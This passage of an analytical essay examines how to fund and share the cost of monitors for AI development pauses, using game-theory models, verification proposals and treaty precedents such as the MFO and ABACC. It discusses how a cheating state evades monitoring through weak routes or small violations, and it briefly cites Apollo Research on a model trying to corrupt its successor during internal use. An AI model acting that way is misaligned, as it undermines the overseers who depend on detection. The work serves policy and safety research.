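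Avenhaus applies the same method to arms control. Suppose that, relative to complying, a state would gain d from undetected cheating and lose b from detected cheating. It complies as long as the probability that the inspector misses the cheating is below b / (b + d). In Gan's example, d is 0.7 and b is 1.5, which gives the same 68%. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time within which inspectors must detect a violation, much like Gan's response window.

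False alarms bring back some random cheating even when the monitor is strong enough. If the state is certain to comply, inspections produce nothing except false alarms, so the inspector would rather stop inspecting, and the state would then cheat. In Avenhaus's equilibrium the state cheats with probability

1 / (1 + s × D / A)

where D is the probability of detecting a violation, A is the probability of a false alarm, and s is the inspector's benefit from detecting a violation, measured in false alarms. If a detection is worth ten false alarms, D is 40% and A is 5%, the state cheats about 1.2% of the time. This equilibrium exists only if the monitor already passes the deterrence test, which false alarms make slightly stricter. Below that level the state always cheats.

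An inspector can remove the remaining cheating by announcing its inspection strategy in advance, provided that the state believes the announcement and so has no reason to hope for a lapse. A joint fund could make the announcement credible by collecting the money at the start and refusing to refund it. This would cost no more than an ordinary budget of the same size, but if the parties provide only half the money needed, it can't make up for the rest.

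Munich also shows that a sufficient budget can be wasted. Avenhaus found that the fares, fines and checks roughly matched his formula, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. Data centre operators who know when inspectors are coming have the same advantage.

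### A weak monitor as reassurance

A monitor too weak to deter violations may still reassure each side that the other is complying. With the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a country complies once it thinks its rival has more than about an 11% chance of complying.

Suppose a country puts that chance at 10%, and the half-funded monitor then reports nothing for 12 months. Assuming no false alarms, a compliant rival would always produce this result, but a cheating one would also go undetected with 83% probability. The clean year raises the country's estimate to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.826), or about 11.9%, just enough for it to comply. Katzke and Futerman don't make this calculation, and the outcome depends on the country starting close to the boundary. A starting estimate of 5% would have risen only to 6%. The country would also have had to hold back during that year, before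 it had enough trust to justify doing so.

### How faster detection can prolong a race

Better monitoring can do harm even when rivals want to stop together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a dangerous technology, though they note that the firms could also represent states. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart after stopping. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have.

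If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends. At some point, the added danger of a further step outweighs the added profit for a firm, even if its rival has stopped. A firm continuing alone would stop there. Either firm can therefore stop at that point, confident that the other will see this and stop too. In every equilibrium, neither firm goes further.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. The delay averages 1/ω, so a higher ω means faster detection. Until the rival finds out, it keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If the delay is too long, stopping alone isn't worthwhile, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, though both firms might still stop together in another equilibrium.

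In their main example, the minimum detection speed that rules out an endless race is

r × g / (λ − g + k)

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms discount the future at a rate r of 0.1, that disasters arrive during a race at a rate λ of 1, that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate g of 0.5, and that its rival's progress lowers it at a rate k of 0.25. These values give a minimum speed of 1/15. A race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster strikes, so a firm would still do well to stop even if the news took 15 units on average to arrive. A joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race, so even a small chance that the rival follows in time justifies the risk.

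When the danger is greater, the firms can rely on slower detection. In Gan's game, greater danger can mean that detection must be faster, because it weakens the threat to restart, whereas here the response to the news is to stop.

Above the minimum speed, each firm would still rather stop second, since it gains ground while its rival stands still. But it gains ground only until it hears that the rival has stopped, so if it hears quickly, it gains little by holding out. How far the firms go past the point where they should have stopped then shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay, so faster detection, so far, only helps.

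This changes when each firm suspects its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", and measure trust by the probability that the rival is rational. A rational firm has four options: race forever, stop first and hope the rival follows, stop on a date when a rational rival would also stop, or let that date pass and wait for proof that the rival has stopped.

Their formulas give the payoffs below when the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The payoffs are multiples of the firm's current profit per unit of time. The payoff from waiting assumes that a rational rival stops on the date.

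| Option | Slow news (ω = 0.3) | Faster news (ω = 1) | Fastest news (ω = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop first | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Stop together on a date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait for proof | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.75 |

When news travels slowly, waiting for proof means a long period of danger, so stopping on the date is better and both firms can stop together. At ω = 1, proof arrives sooner and each firm would rather let the other stop first and follow later, so neither stops on the date. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At ω = 2, news travels fast enough that a firm gains by stopping first, even if its rival would otherwise keep racing.

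In this example, the joint stop fails once the detection speed ω rises above about 0.43, and no other way of stopping becomes worthwhile until ω reaches about 1.79. If a fund paid for faster detection but ran out of money between those two speeds, the firms would be worse off than with a slower monitor.

More generally, Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust. With low trust, the firms race forever in every equilibrium. With medium trust, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, the probability that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises. The boundaries between the zones shift as detection gets faster, so the same level of trust can go from medium to low and then to high.

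The recovery at high detection speed is limited. At ω = 2 and odds of 0.09, the upper limit on the probability of an endless race between rational firms is about 90%, and even instant detection lowers it only to 30%. Faster detection also does harm only in a narrow range of trust. By the paper's formulas, this range runs from about a 7% to a 12% chance that the rival is rational. Above 12%, faster detection moves the firms directly from medium to high trust. Below about 5%, no detection speed gets them out of low trust.

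The result doesn't transfer directly to a monitored pause, because firms in the model cannot restart once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, the threat to do so might support an earlier stop, which is how deterrence works in Gan's game. Their result is more relevant to steps a country can't easily reverse, such as dismantling a data centre, than to a pause it can end within weeks.

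Their monitor also reports only that a firm has stopped. When it reports nothing, the rival may still be advancing or the report may be late, so a firm that delays stopping runs no risk of exposure. A monitor that could show which firm was still running after the agreed date would make delay less attractive, especially if the agreement penalised it. A partial budget may therefore do more good if it is spent on checking whether firms have stopped by the agreed date than on getting faster reports afterwards.

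### The route a cheat would choose

The calculations so far treat the chance of detection as a single number, but a country can usually cheat in several ways. It could run forbidden training inside a data centre it has declared, or build one it hasn't. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared models and their outputs came from the declared work, that declared models, data and code have the required properties, that declared work accounts for all use of the known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. They argue that a country that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system detects cheating only as well as its weakest part.

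Suppose a monitor has a 60% chance of detecting forbidden training in a declared data centre and a 10% chance of detecting it in a hidden one. The average is 35%, which is above the 32% that Gan's example requires. But a country that cheats will use the hidden centre, where its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.98, compared with 2.5 for complying. Raising the chance of detection in the declared centre from 60% to 90% would cost a great deal and leave the payoff from cheating unchanged.

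The same money could deter if the parties divided it differently. In Gan's model, a 60% chance of detection within 12 months on one route takes 0.0764 findings a month, and a 10% chance on the other takes 0.0088. If findings cost the same on both routes, dividing the total equally gives a 40% chance on each, which is enough to deter. Three quarters of the total, also divided equally, gives 32% on each, which can still deter.

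The best detection rate can differ between routes, because some routes give the cheat a lower payoff. A hidden data centre costs more to build and may be slower to use. If those drawbacks lower the payoff from a secret advance by about 0.53, the 10% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating by that route. Avenhaus describes a similar result from the arms-control literature, in which inspectors must put more effort into places where cheating is more profitable. The weakest part of a monitoring system is therefore the route with the highest expected payoff for the cheat, which may not be the route with the lowest detection rate.

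Baker and colleagues qualify their own rule by noting that a country could combine small violations, for instance by using some unaccounted computing time in declared data centres along with a few hidden chips. Small violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise when a method relies on sampling and approximation. If two checks each miss violations below 5% of a country's computing power, the country can use nearly 10% for violations without either check detecting them. A fund that tests each check only against large violations would miss this weakness.

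But partial checks can strengthen each other when they cover the same route. Two independent checks that each have a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre have a 36% chance together, although neither would deter alone. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each covering all four tasks, partly for this redundancy. A limited fund would therefore do better to buy a modest check on every route than an excellent check on one. If it can't afford enough detection on every route where cheating would be worthwhile, it still faces the problem of half a monitor.

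### Money for research and money for a monitor

Research on monitoring tools can make better use of partial funding than a working monitor can. If a monitor runs at half strength for a year, a country may cheat undetected that year, and more money the next year can't undo that. An unfinished research project can resume when more money arrives. A small research budget also doesn't put either country at risk, because the research doesn't require them to pause while relying on an inadequate check.

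Early research is also valuable because political agreement can come faster than technology. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation. They think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss might do the same. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could then start with little preparation. But Baker and colleagues expect countries to be able to get around monitoring devices in or near AI chips until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially. If that work begins only after a shock, the opportunity for agreement may pass before the devices are ready.

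Gan's example can give a rough value for keeping the option open. Suppose monitoring currently costs too much for any agreement to hold, and research has a 50% chance of bringing the price down to the 27 Gan assumes. Suppose also a 20% chance that the two countries will later want a deal. With monitoring at the threshold, an agreement leaves each country 0.64 better off than a race. The research is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.064, to each country, about 7% of what a full monitor would cost it. The probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows that a modest sum can be worth spending even when a deal is unlikely.

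Research can also fail to help. If it lowers the price of monitoring from 60 to 50 and then stops, no agreement becomes possible, because monitoring in the example is affordable only below 47. Chips and training methods change quickly, so a tool built ten years before a treaty may no longer work on the machines it has to monitor. Governments may also point to a research programme as proof of progress while they continue to race.

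Trials are a useful step between research and a working monitor. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and *red teaming*, in which a friendly team tries to defeat the system. A trial could also measure how often a monitor finds a hidden training run, so the countries could learn whether they have paid for half the threshold or all of it. This would take many attempts. In 20 attempts, a monitor at the threshold would find about six hidden runs on average and one at half strength three or four, so luck could easily hide the difference. In 100 attempts, the averages would be about 32 and 17, which are much easier to tell apart. Even then, the result would hold only for the ways of cheating that the friendly team tried.

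## Dividing the cost between rival states

Two countries that know what a sufficient monitor costs still have to agree on how to split the cost. In Gan's main example this is easy because the countries are alike. Each pays 0.86 for an agreement worth 1.5 to it, for a net gain of 0.64. Real rivals differ, and one may have more data centres or keep its AI work on military sites where every visit takes weeks to arrange. A cost-sharing rule that sounds fair can then lead one country to refuse an agreement that the two could afford together.

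### An unequal bill

Suppose the price of monitoring, η, is 27 for one country and 54 for the other. Gan's formulas allow different prices, but this calculation is not in the paper.

The deterrence threshold stays at 0.0319 findings a month because it does not depend on the price of monitoring. At that intensity, monitoring costs the low-cost country 0.86 and the high-cost country 1.72. The agreement is worth only 1.5 to each, so the high-cost country refuses.

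The high-cost country is short by 0.22. The low-cost country would be 0.64 better off under the agreement than in a race, so it can pay the missing 0.22 and still gain about 0.4. Any contribution between 0.22 and 0.64 leaves both countries willing to sign. If the price is 54 for both, the total cost of 3.45 exceeds the total gain of 3.0, so no division of the cost works.

Such a contribution doesn't weaken deterrence, because the money is spent before either country chooses whether to comply. But it gives the high-cost country a reason to exaggerate its price. If its true price were 40, it would pay 1.28 and sign without help, but by claiming 54 it could obtain at least 0.22 from its rival. The low-cost country can limit this by paying for named equipment or a share of audited bills instead of a lump sum.

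### Five ways to share it

The table shows how five rules divide the total cost of 2.59 in the unequal case. It takes the cost of monitoring to be 0.86 for the low-cost country's sites and 1.72 for the high-cost country's. In the fourth row, the low-cost country is the richer one.

| Rule | Low-cost country pays | High-cost country pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays for being inspected | 0.86 | 1.72 | High-cost country refuses |
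| Each pays for inspecting the other | 1.72 | 0.86 | Low-cost country refuses |
| Equal shares | 1.29 | 1.29 | Both sign |
| Ability to pay, split 60 to 40 | 1.55 | 1.03 | Low-cost country refuses |
| A third party pays one third, the rivals halve the rest | 0.86 | 0.86 | Both sign |

Whether it is the inspected or the inspecting country, a state refuses to sign if it must pay for inspections alone. Without outside money, both states sign only if each pays between 42% and 58% of the total cost.

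Making each country pay for its own inspection gives it a reason to keep inspection cheap, for example by putting its chips in a few large buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies this rule to declared stockpiles. A state that has chemical weapons pays to destroy them and, unless the treaty organisation's executive council decides otherwise, pays for the international inspectors who check their storage and destruction. For AI, the rule would penalise honesty, because a country that declares every data centre pays more than one that hides some. A government can also deliberately weaken the monitor by paying its bill late.

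If each country instead pays to inspect the other, neither can cut the funding of the inspectors checking it. Each can also buy as much assurance as it thinks it needs. But the inspected country can raise its rival's costs by scattering its chips or delaying access, and the richer country ends up better informed than the poorer one. The two countries also lose the savings from developing equipment jointly.

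*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that two American and Soviet arms control efforts, the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the START treaties, made each party responsible for verification. Under the paper's draft treaty for AI, the United States and China would each check compliance independently, while a common technical body would track chips and coordinate inspections.

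Scher and colleagues would fund that common body through assessed contributions from the members of an executive council, at first only the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus both the budget and each member's share. This leaves the hardest question, how to split the cost, to later negotiation, and it lets either country block a new budget. One remedy would be to continue last year's budget automatically until the two agree on a new one.

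International organisations often divide costs by ability to pay, because poorer members can't afford equal shares. This works well when members' incomes roughly match what they gain, which may not be the case for two AI powers. A rich country that is far ahead may gain little from a pause, while a poorer one may gain a great deal from avoiding a race it expects to lose. A government might recover its share from its AI companies, but this doesn't change how the two countries divide the bill.

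Splitting the cost equally requires no information about either country's income, costs or fears, and it fits naturally with an equal say. Equal shares work in the table because both countries gain the same amount. Gan also examines unequal stakes, where the leading country might expect more than half of strategic control, both under restraint and in a race. If the leader would get 55%, the follower's temptation to cheat, ξ, rises from 0.38 to 0.48, because the follower has a smaller share to protect by complying and more to gain by taking everything.

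If the leader's share rises to 65%, which is beyond the cases Gan reports, splitting the cost equally no longer works. With the price of monitoring at 27 for both countries, deterring the follower then costs each of them 1.49. Before paying that cost, the leader gains 1.68 from the agreement but the follower gains only 1.32, so the follower refuses. The leader could cover the follower's shortfall of 0.17, but its own net gain would then be only about 0.02.

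If each country paid in proportion to its gain, the leader would pay 56% of the bill and the follower 44%, and both would sign. This rule produces an agreement whenever the total gain exceeds the total cost. It is also the easiest rule to manipulate, because only each government knows how much it fears a race, and each would understate this fear to pay less. Equal shares are cruder but give governments less opportunity to lie.

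A third party can sometimes save an agreement that the rivals can't pay for. When the price is 54 for both countries, they are 0.45 short between them, so an outside contribution of about 13% of the bill would be enough. Other countries have a reason to contribute, because an AI catastrophe would probably spread beyond the country that caused it, but they also have a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. A rival may also distrust money from the other side's ally, particularly if the ally wants a say in how the inspectors work.

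### Free riding and refunds

When two countries pay into a common pool, each would prefer the other to provide the money. How serious this problem is depends on whether slightly less money would still buy a useful monitor. Economists use the term *threshold public good* for something that benefits everyone but exists only if contributions reach a set total.

Suppose both countries face a price of 27 and the pool needs 1.72. If one country is certain to pay 0.86, the other does best by paying exactly 0.86 too. Paying less would save a little but lose an agreement worth 1.5, and any extra would be wasted. With an ordinary public good, by contrast, a member can usually cut its contribution and lose very little.

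But many other outcomes are stable. If one country pays 1.5, the other does best by paying 0.22, so each has a reason to make a low offer and insist that it can't go higher. If one pays nothing, the other does best by paying nothing too, because funding the monitor alone would cost it 1.72 for a gain of 1.5. Two governments that both want the monitor can therefore fail to fund it, either because they can't agree on shares or because each expects the other not to pay.

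Uncertainty about how much money is enough brings back ordinary free riding. Suppose the countries know only that the sufficient total is between 1 and 3, with every value equally likely. An extra 0.1 from one country raises the chance of reaching the target by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.075 to that country. That is less than the 0.1 it would spend, so it keeps the money, even though the contribution would be worth 0.15 to the two countries together. If trials narrowed the range to between 1.2 and 2.2, the extra 0.1 would be worth 0.15 to the contributor alone, and it would pay. Testing a monitor before funding it can therefore make the funding easier to raise.

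Matched payments deal with each country's fear of being the only one to pay. The countries divide their contributions into monthly instalments, and each pays an instalment only after the other has paid the previous one. If one country stops paying, the other can stop too, having paid at most one instalment more than its rival. Matching can't recover money already spent on a monitor that never reached the required strength.

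An *escrow* account solves this by having a neutral party hold the contributions until the full amount has arrived. If it doesn't arrive by a set date, everyone gets a refund. Suppose a country must decide whether to pay 0.86 without knowing whether its rival will. Without a refund, it pays only if it thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to pay (0.86 divided by 1.5). With a refund, it loses nothing if the rival stays out, so even a small chance is enough.

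Refunds don't settle the argument over shares. They can even prolong it, because a country whose low offer fails gets its money back and can try again. A deadline helps only if both governments believe that the offer will lapse. Contributions should be refundable until the pool is full and locked in afterwards, because a country that could withdraw its money after the monitor had started could threaten to do so whenever it disliked a finding.

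Escrow can also hold a deposit that a country forfeits if the monitor catches it cheating. In Gan's example, a deposit of 0.5 from each country lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence from 32% to 26%, and each country's monitoring cost from 0.86 to 0.68. A country that complies gets its deposit back. The rival shouldn't receive a forfeited deposit, because that would reward false accusations. Finding somebody to hold the money may be difficult, because each government will worry that the other could seize or freeze it.

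### Who pays for existing monitors

Egypt and Israel have shared the cost of a monitoring force for more than forty years. In their 1979 peace treaty, they agreed to ask the United Nations for a force and observers in the Sinai Peninsula, but the Security Council would not approve them. The two countries then created the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) in 1981 to observe, verify and report on the treaty's security terms, according to the MFO. The United States helped set it up and pledged to pay a third of its annual operating expenses if Congress provides the money.

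According to the MFO's *Independent auditor's report*, Egypt, Israel and the United States each contributed $24 million in the year to 30 September 2025, the same as the year before. Operating expenses were $74.9 million. Other donor states gave about $1.9 million towards them, and interest and investment gains covered most of the rest.

Outside donors paid about 2.5% of the operating costs of the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), although many countries benefit from peace between Egypt and Israel. An AI monitor that relied on voluntary donations from the rest of the world might not raise a larger share of its costs. However, fourteen states, including the United States, also help the MFO by supplying military personnel.

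The United States also pays more than its equal share. It gave another $10 million that year to a separate fund for protecting the force, which brought its total to $34 million. It paid a larger share at the beginning, too, when the US law reproduced by GovInfo let its share reach 60% of the cost of establishing the MFO and running it until September 1982. After that, the law limited the US share to a third of annual operating costs. Funding for an AI monitor could follow the same sequence, with an outside country paying more for the first equipment and less once inspections are routine.

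The legal limit also makes it hard for a government to give way in an argument over shares. If its own law forbids it to pay more than a third, the others have to pay the rest or accept a smaller budget.

The MFO's founding protocol also requires Egypt and Israel to share equally any expenses that other sources don't cover. Without the American contribution, each would owe about $36 million instead of $24 million. The monitor therefore has a claim to its full budget even if the United States leaves, but a U.S. decision to stop contributing could raise both countries' bills by half.

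Several routines protect the budget from smaller shocks. According to MFO's *Financial Information*, the three main contributors review a four-year financial plan at an annual meeting and approve each year's operating budget. They then commit their contributions for the year, and the MFO draws the money monthly, taking only what it needs for the next 30 to 45 days. It puts unspent money into a reserve.

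That reserve stood at $27.3 million in September 2025. If the MFO could use all of it, the reserve could replace one main contributor's payments for nearly 14 months. The response window in Gan's example is 12 months, so a similar reserve would keep an AI monitor working long enough to detect and respond to a secret advance by a country that had stopped paying. If the reserve covered only two or three months, a country could weaken the monitor by withholding payment and then cheat.

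None of the three main contributors was behind when the 2025 accounts closed. Only Switzerland and Germany had unpaid pledges. The Washington Institute reports that the Trump administration proposed ending all US funding for international peacekeeping operations except the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO). Recent experience therefore doesn't show how the arrangement would cope if a main contributor left.

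Verifying an agreement between Egypt and Israel is easier than verifying one on AI. Soldiers and armoured vehicles in a desert are much more visible than a training run inside a data centre. Egypt and Israel also both have close ties to the United States, which can act as an outside guarantor. It can't do that for an AI agreement in which it is one of the rivals.

The agency that Argentina and Brazil run to monitor their nuclear programmes is closer to a two-party fund. The two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) through an agreement of 18 July 1991, according to ENULA's *32 aniversario de la agencia brasileno argentina de contabilidad y control* (2023). ABACC regularly checks that nuclear material in both countries is used only for peaceful purposes.

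ABACC's *Annual Report* (2017) put the agency's 2015 budget at about $5 million, which covered all of that year's inspections. The figure is old, and counting nuclear material is a different job from checking what chips are computing, but such a small budget is another reason to think the price of monitoring in Gan's example is too high.

Both countries also contribute people. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) mentions a general safeguards course for Brazilian inspectors and one on containment and surveillance for Argentine inspectors. ABACC meets regularly with the two national authorities and with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects nuclear material in both countries. The IAEA's inspectors offer some protection if ABACC runs short of money, although they might not replace everything it does.

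Larger bodies spread the cost over many members. The IAEA and the preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban treaty both base their scales of contributions on the United Nations scale, which depends mainly on national income. This limits the harm when a small member doesn't pay, but a large member can still leave a big shortfall, and the usual penalty takes effect slowly. At the UN, a country can fall up to two years behind before it risks losing its vote in the General Assembly. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Administration Proposes Scrapping UN Peacekeeping Funding* put what the United States owed in 2025, including that year's bill, at nearly $1.5 billion for the regular budget and nearly $1.2 billion for peacekeeping.

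That penalty would work poorly for an AI monitor. Two years is twice the response window in Gan's example, so a country could stop paying, let inspections lapse and complete a secret advance before the penalty took effect. In a fund with two members, taking away one country's vote would also give the other sole control of the monitor. A two-country agreement could instead treat a missed payment as a breach after a month or two, and use the reserve to pay the inspectors in the meantime.

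### Paying with technology

A country can also contribute in kind. It might supply instruments and staff, as the Americans and Soviets did in their 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, when each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. A country that leads in AI could also offer technology to a rival that agrees to limit its own development.

In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model this kind of bargain. Two states build up knowledge of AI, and one starts ahead. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, which gives the state that reaches it a lasting benefit and harms the other.

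Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, both return to racing permanently. The leader gains because it is sure to finish first and the laggard causes no accidents. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but it gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research.

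Whether both accept can depend on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it thinks its chance of winning is good enough. With a gap of three or more, the leader is confident enough to stop sharing. The bargain also depends on high stakes. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the leader prefers not to share at any gap, because it no longer fears a race enough to make sharing worthwhile.

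A promise of regular cash payments from the leader to the laggard can unravel. A laggard that takes the cash and does no research falls further behind each year, until it can no longer threaten a race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before it reaches that point. The leader, expecting that, will stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first payment. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take it and race anyway. Shared technology avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to restart. Stafford and Trager also find cases where only regular cash payments work, so neither method is always better.

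This unravelling is less of a danger when both countries pause and contribute to a monitor, because the leader's advantage doesn't grow in the same way. But it is a reason to be careful with any deal in which one country is paid to pause while the other continues.

Stafford and Trager then test whether the bargain holds when monitoring is poor. In one version, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard might reach transformative AI first by cheating, and if it fails, it still receives the leader's technology. But it has to pay for the research, and an accident would expose the cheating. If transformative AI is likely to take a long time, or accidents are frequent or harmful enough, cheating isn't worthwhile and the bargain holds without inspections.

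In the other version, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader promises to share one piece of technology at fixed intervals instead of after each discovery. This can also work, but a leader that has had a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating. The deal can therefore collapse even though both sides kept to it.

These results come from numerical searches and hold only for some values of the model's inputs. In each version, only one side is unable to check the other, so the results don't show that a deal would survive if neither could. The restraint in the model also differs from a mutual pause. The leader keeps developing AI and eventually builds transformative AI, which would not reassure a government that fears any country building it. In a mutual pause, the leader makes no new discoveries, so each piece of technology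 it hands over narrows the gap.

Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected to a permanent division between those allowed to have them and everyone else. The final text of 1968 therefore promised these countries access to peaceful nuclear technology and required them to accept IAEA inspections. On this account, the offer of technology helped persuade them to accept verification as well as to forgo the weapons.

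Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, disputes that reading, arguing that the United States had not committed to helping the states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it shared technology with some countries outside the treaty. The effects are also disputed. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. But some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue the weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. But countries with little interest in nuclear weapons may have been more willing to join.

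The choice of technology therefore matters. In Gan's model, if the weaker country had as much computing power as the leader but remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would cost each country about 2.35. Neither would sign, because each would gain only 1.5. Paying a rival in advanced chips could thus make monitoring cost more than the agreement is worth.

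Safety research looks like a better form of payment. Gan simulates an agreement in which the weaker country matches the leader's safety work, and finds that this lowers the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third without helping the weaker country catch up. In the game, that reduction raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. By the same formulas, an agreement at the start of the pause would then survive a monitoring price of 54 for both countries, with each paying 1.44 for a gain of 1.60. Without the reduction, no division of the cost could make that price affordable. In Gan's simulation the weaker country does the research itself, but the leader might produce much of the same benefit by sharing its results, provided they did not also help build stronger models.

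## When competing companies pay for a common monitor

Rival AI companies under one government, unlike rival states, can sign contracts that a court will enforce, and a regulator can fine a company that breaks a promise. In Gan's example of two countries, deterrence requires a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance, because the cheater's only punishment is a race. If a court could add a penalty worth 2 on the example's scale, a 17% chance would be enough. But competition law forbids many agreements between rivals to hold back, and courts won't enforce those agreements.

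### Whether companies need a monitor at all

Companies that feared a disaster enough might slow down without any agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, at a speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or public institutions, rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. The firms face no danger while the more advanced one stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both risk the same profit-ending disaster as in *Racing to Ruin*, but here a firm that stops can restart. *Pacing* means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

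A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, and firms discount the future at rate r. Suppose that above the threshold disasters arrive at a constant rate λ. As multiples of a firm's current profit, pacing together forever is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

and racing together forever is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Fudenberg and Koh use the values α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5 in one of their examples. With these values, pacing is worth 0.40, while racing is worth 0.42 if λ is 0.4 and 0.34 if λ is 0.9.

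Pacing can last only if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. Below that, either firm does better by racing alone. The firm that races sets the frontier, so it runs the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much. When λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 here, a permanent race is unstable. A firm with a small lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because the risk it avoids outweighs the profit it loses. Between 0.5 and 1.0, the firms may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5 if g rises to 0.75.

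This assumes that each firm can see the other's capability at every moment. AI companies use their strongest models internally before outsiders see them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay during which a firm can race unseen. Between the two cutoffs, pacing then depends on each firm's threat to race permanently if it observes anything inconsistent with its rival pacing. If a firm detects its rival's racing late, it can't close the lead that the rival has already built. The table applies their formula to the same example.

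| Disaster rate above the threshold, λ | Average time to disaster | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.50 | None, because the firms race anyway |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | Any delay |

A monitor is therefore useless to firms that see little danger, and firms that see a great deal can pace without one. Between those extremes, a monitor can determine whether the firms pace. At a rate of 0.6, pacing is possible only if each firm learns of the other's cheating within about 5% of the average time to disaster. At 0.9, the limit is about 55% of that time. With any delay, both firms may still race at every level of danger, so learning of cheating sooner makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

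Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator inside each company could shorten or remove the delay. The threat depends only on whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace, so a yes-or-no report would probably be enough.

Their version with a delay assumes that risk begins only at release. But Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, when the model might, for example, try to corrupt its successor. Apollo adds that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If so, a hidden race is dangerous from the start, and a monitor that reports only at release would report too late.

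Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about voluntary restraint. In his illustrative example, three labs each put half their computing power into research on stronger models. In 18 months, they go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule on research shares, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would stretch this period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 6%. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability would fall to 57%.

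The two models give different results mainly because Gan's labs each choose a research share once and keep it. No lab can threaten to speed up if another does, and this threat restrains Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that the labs race at the 50% share, so the race is an assumption of the example. If companies can see and respond to each other's progress, a monitor might support pacing without a formal limit. If they can't, they need a rule that binds all of them and a monitor to check it.

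### What the companies have promised

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". He called this the key step in making any commitment to pace development verifiable, according to the text reproduced in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether each company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed at once, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

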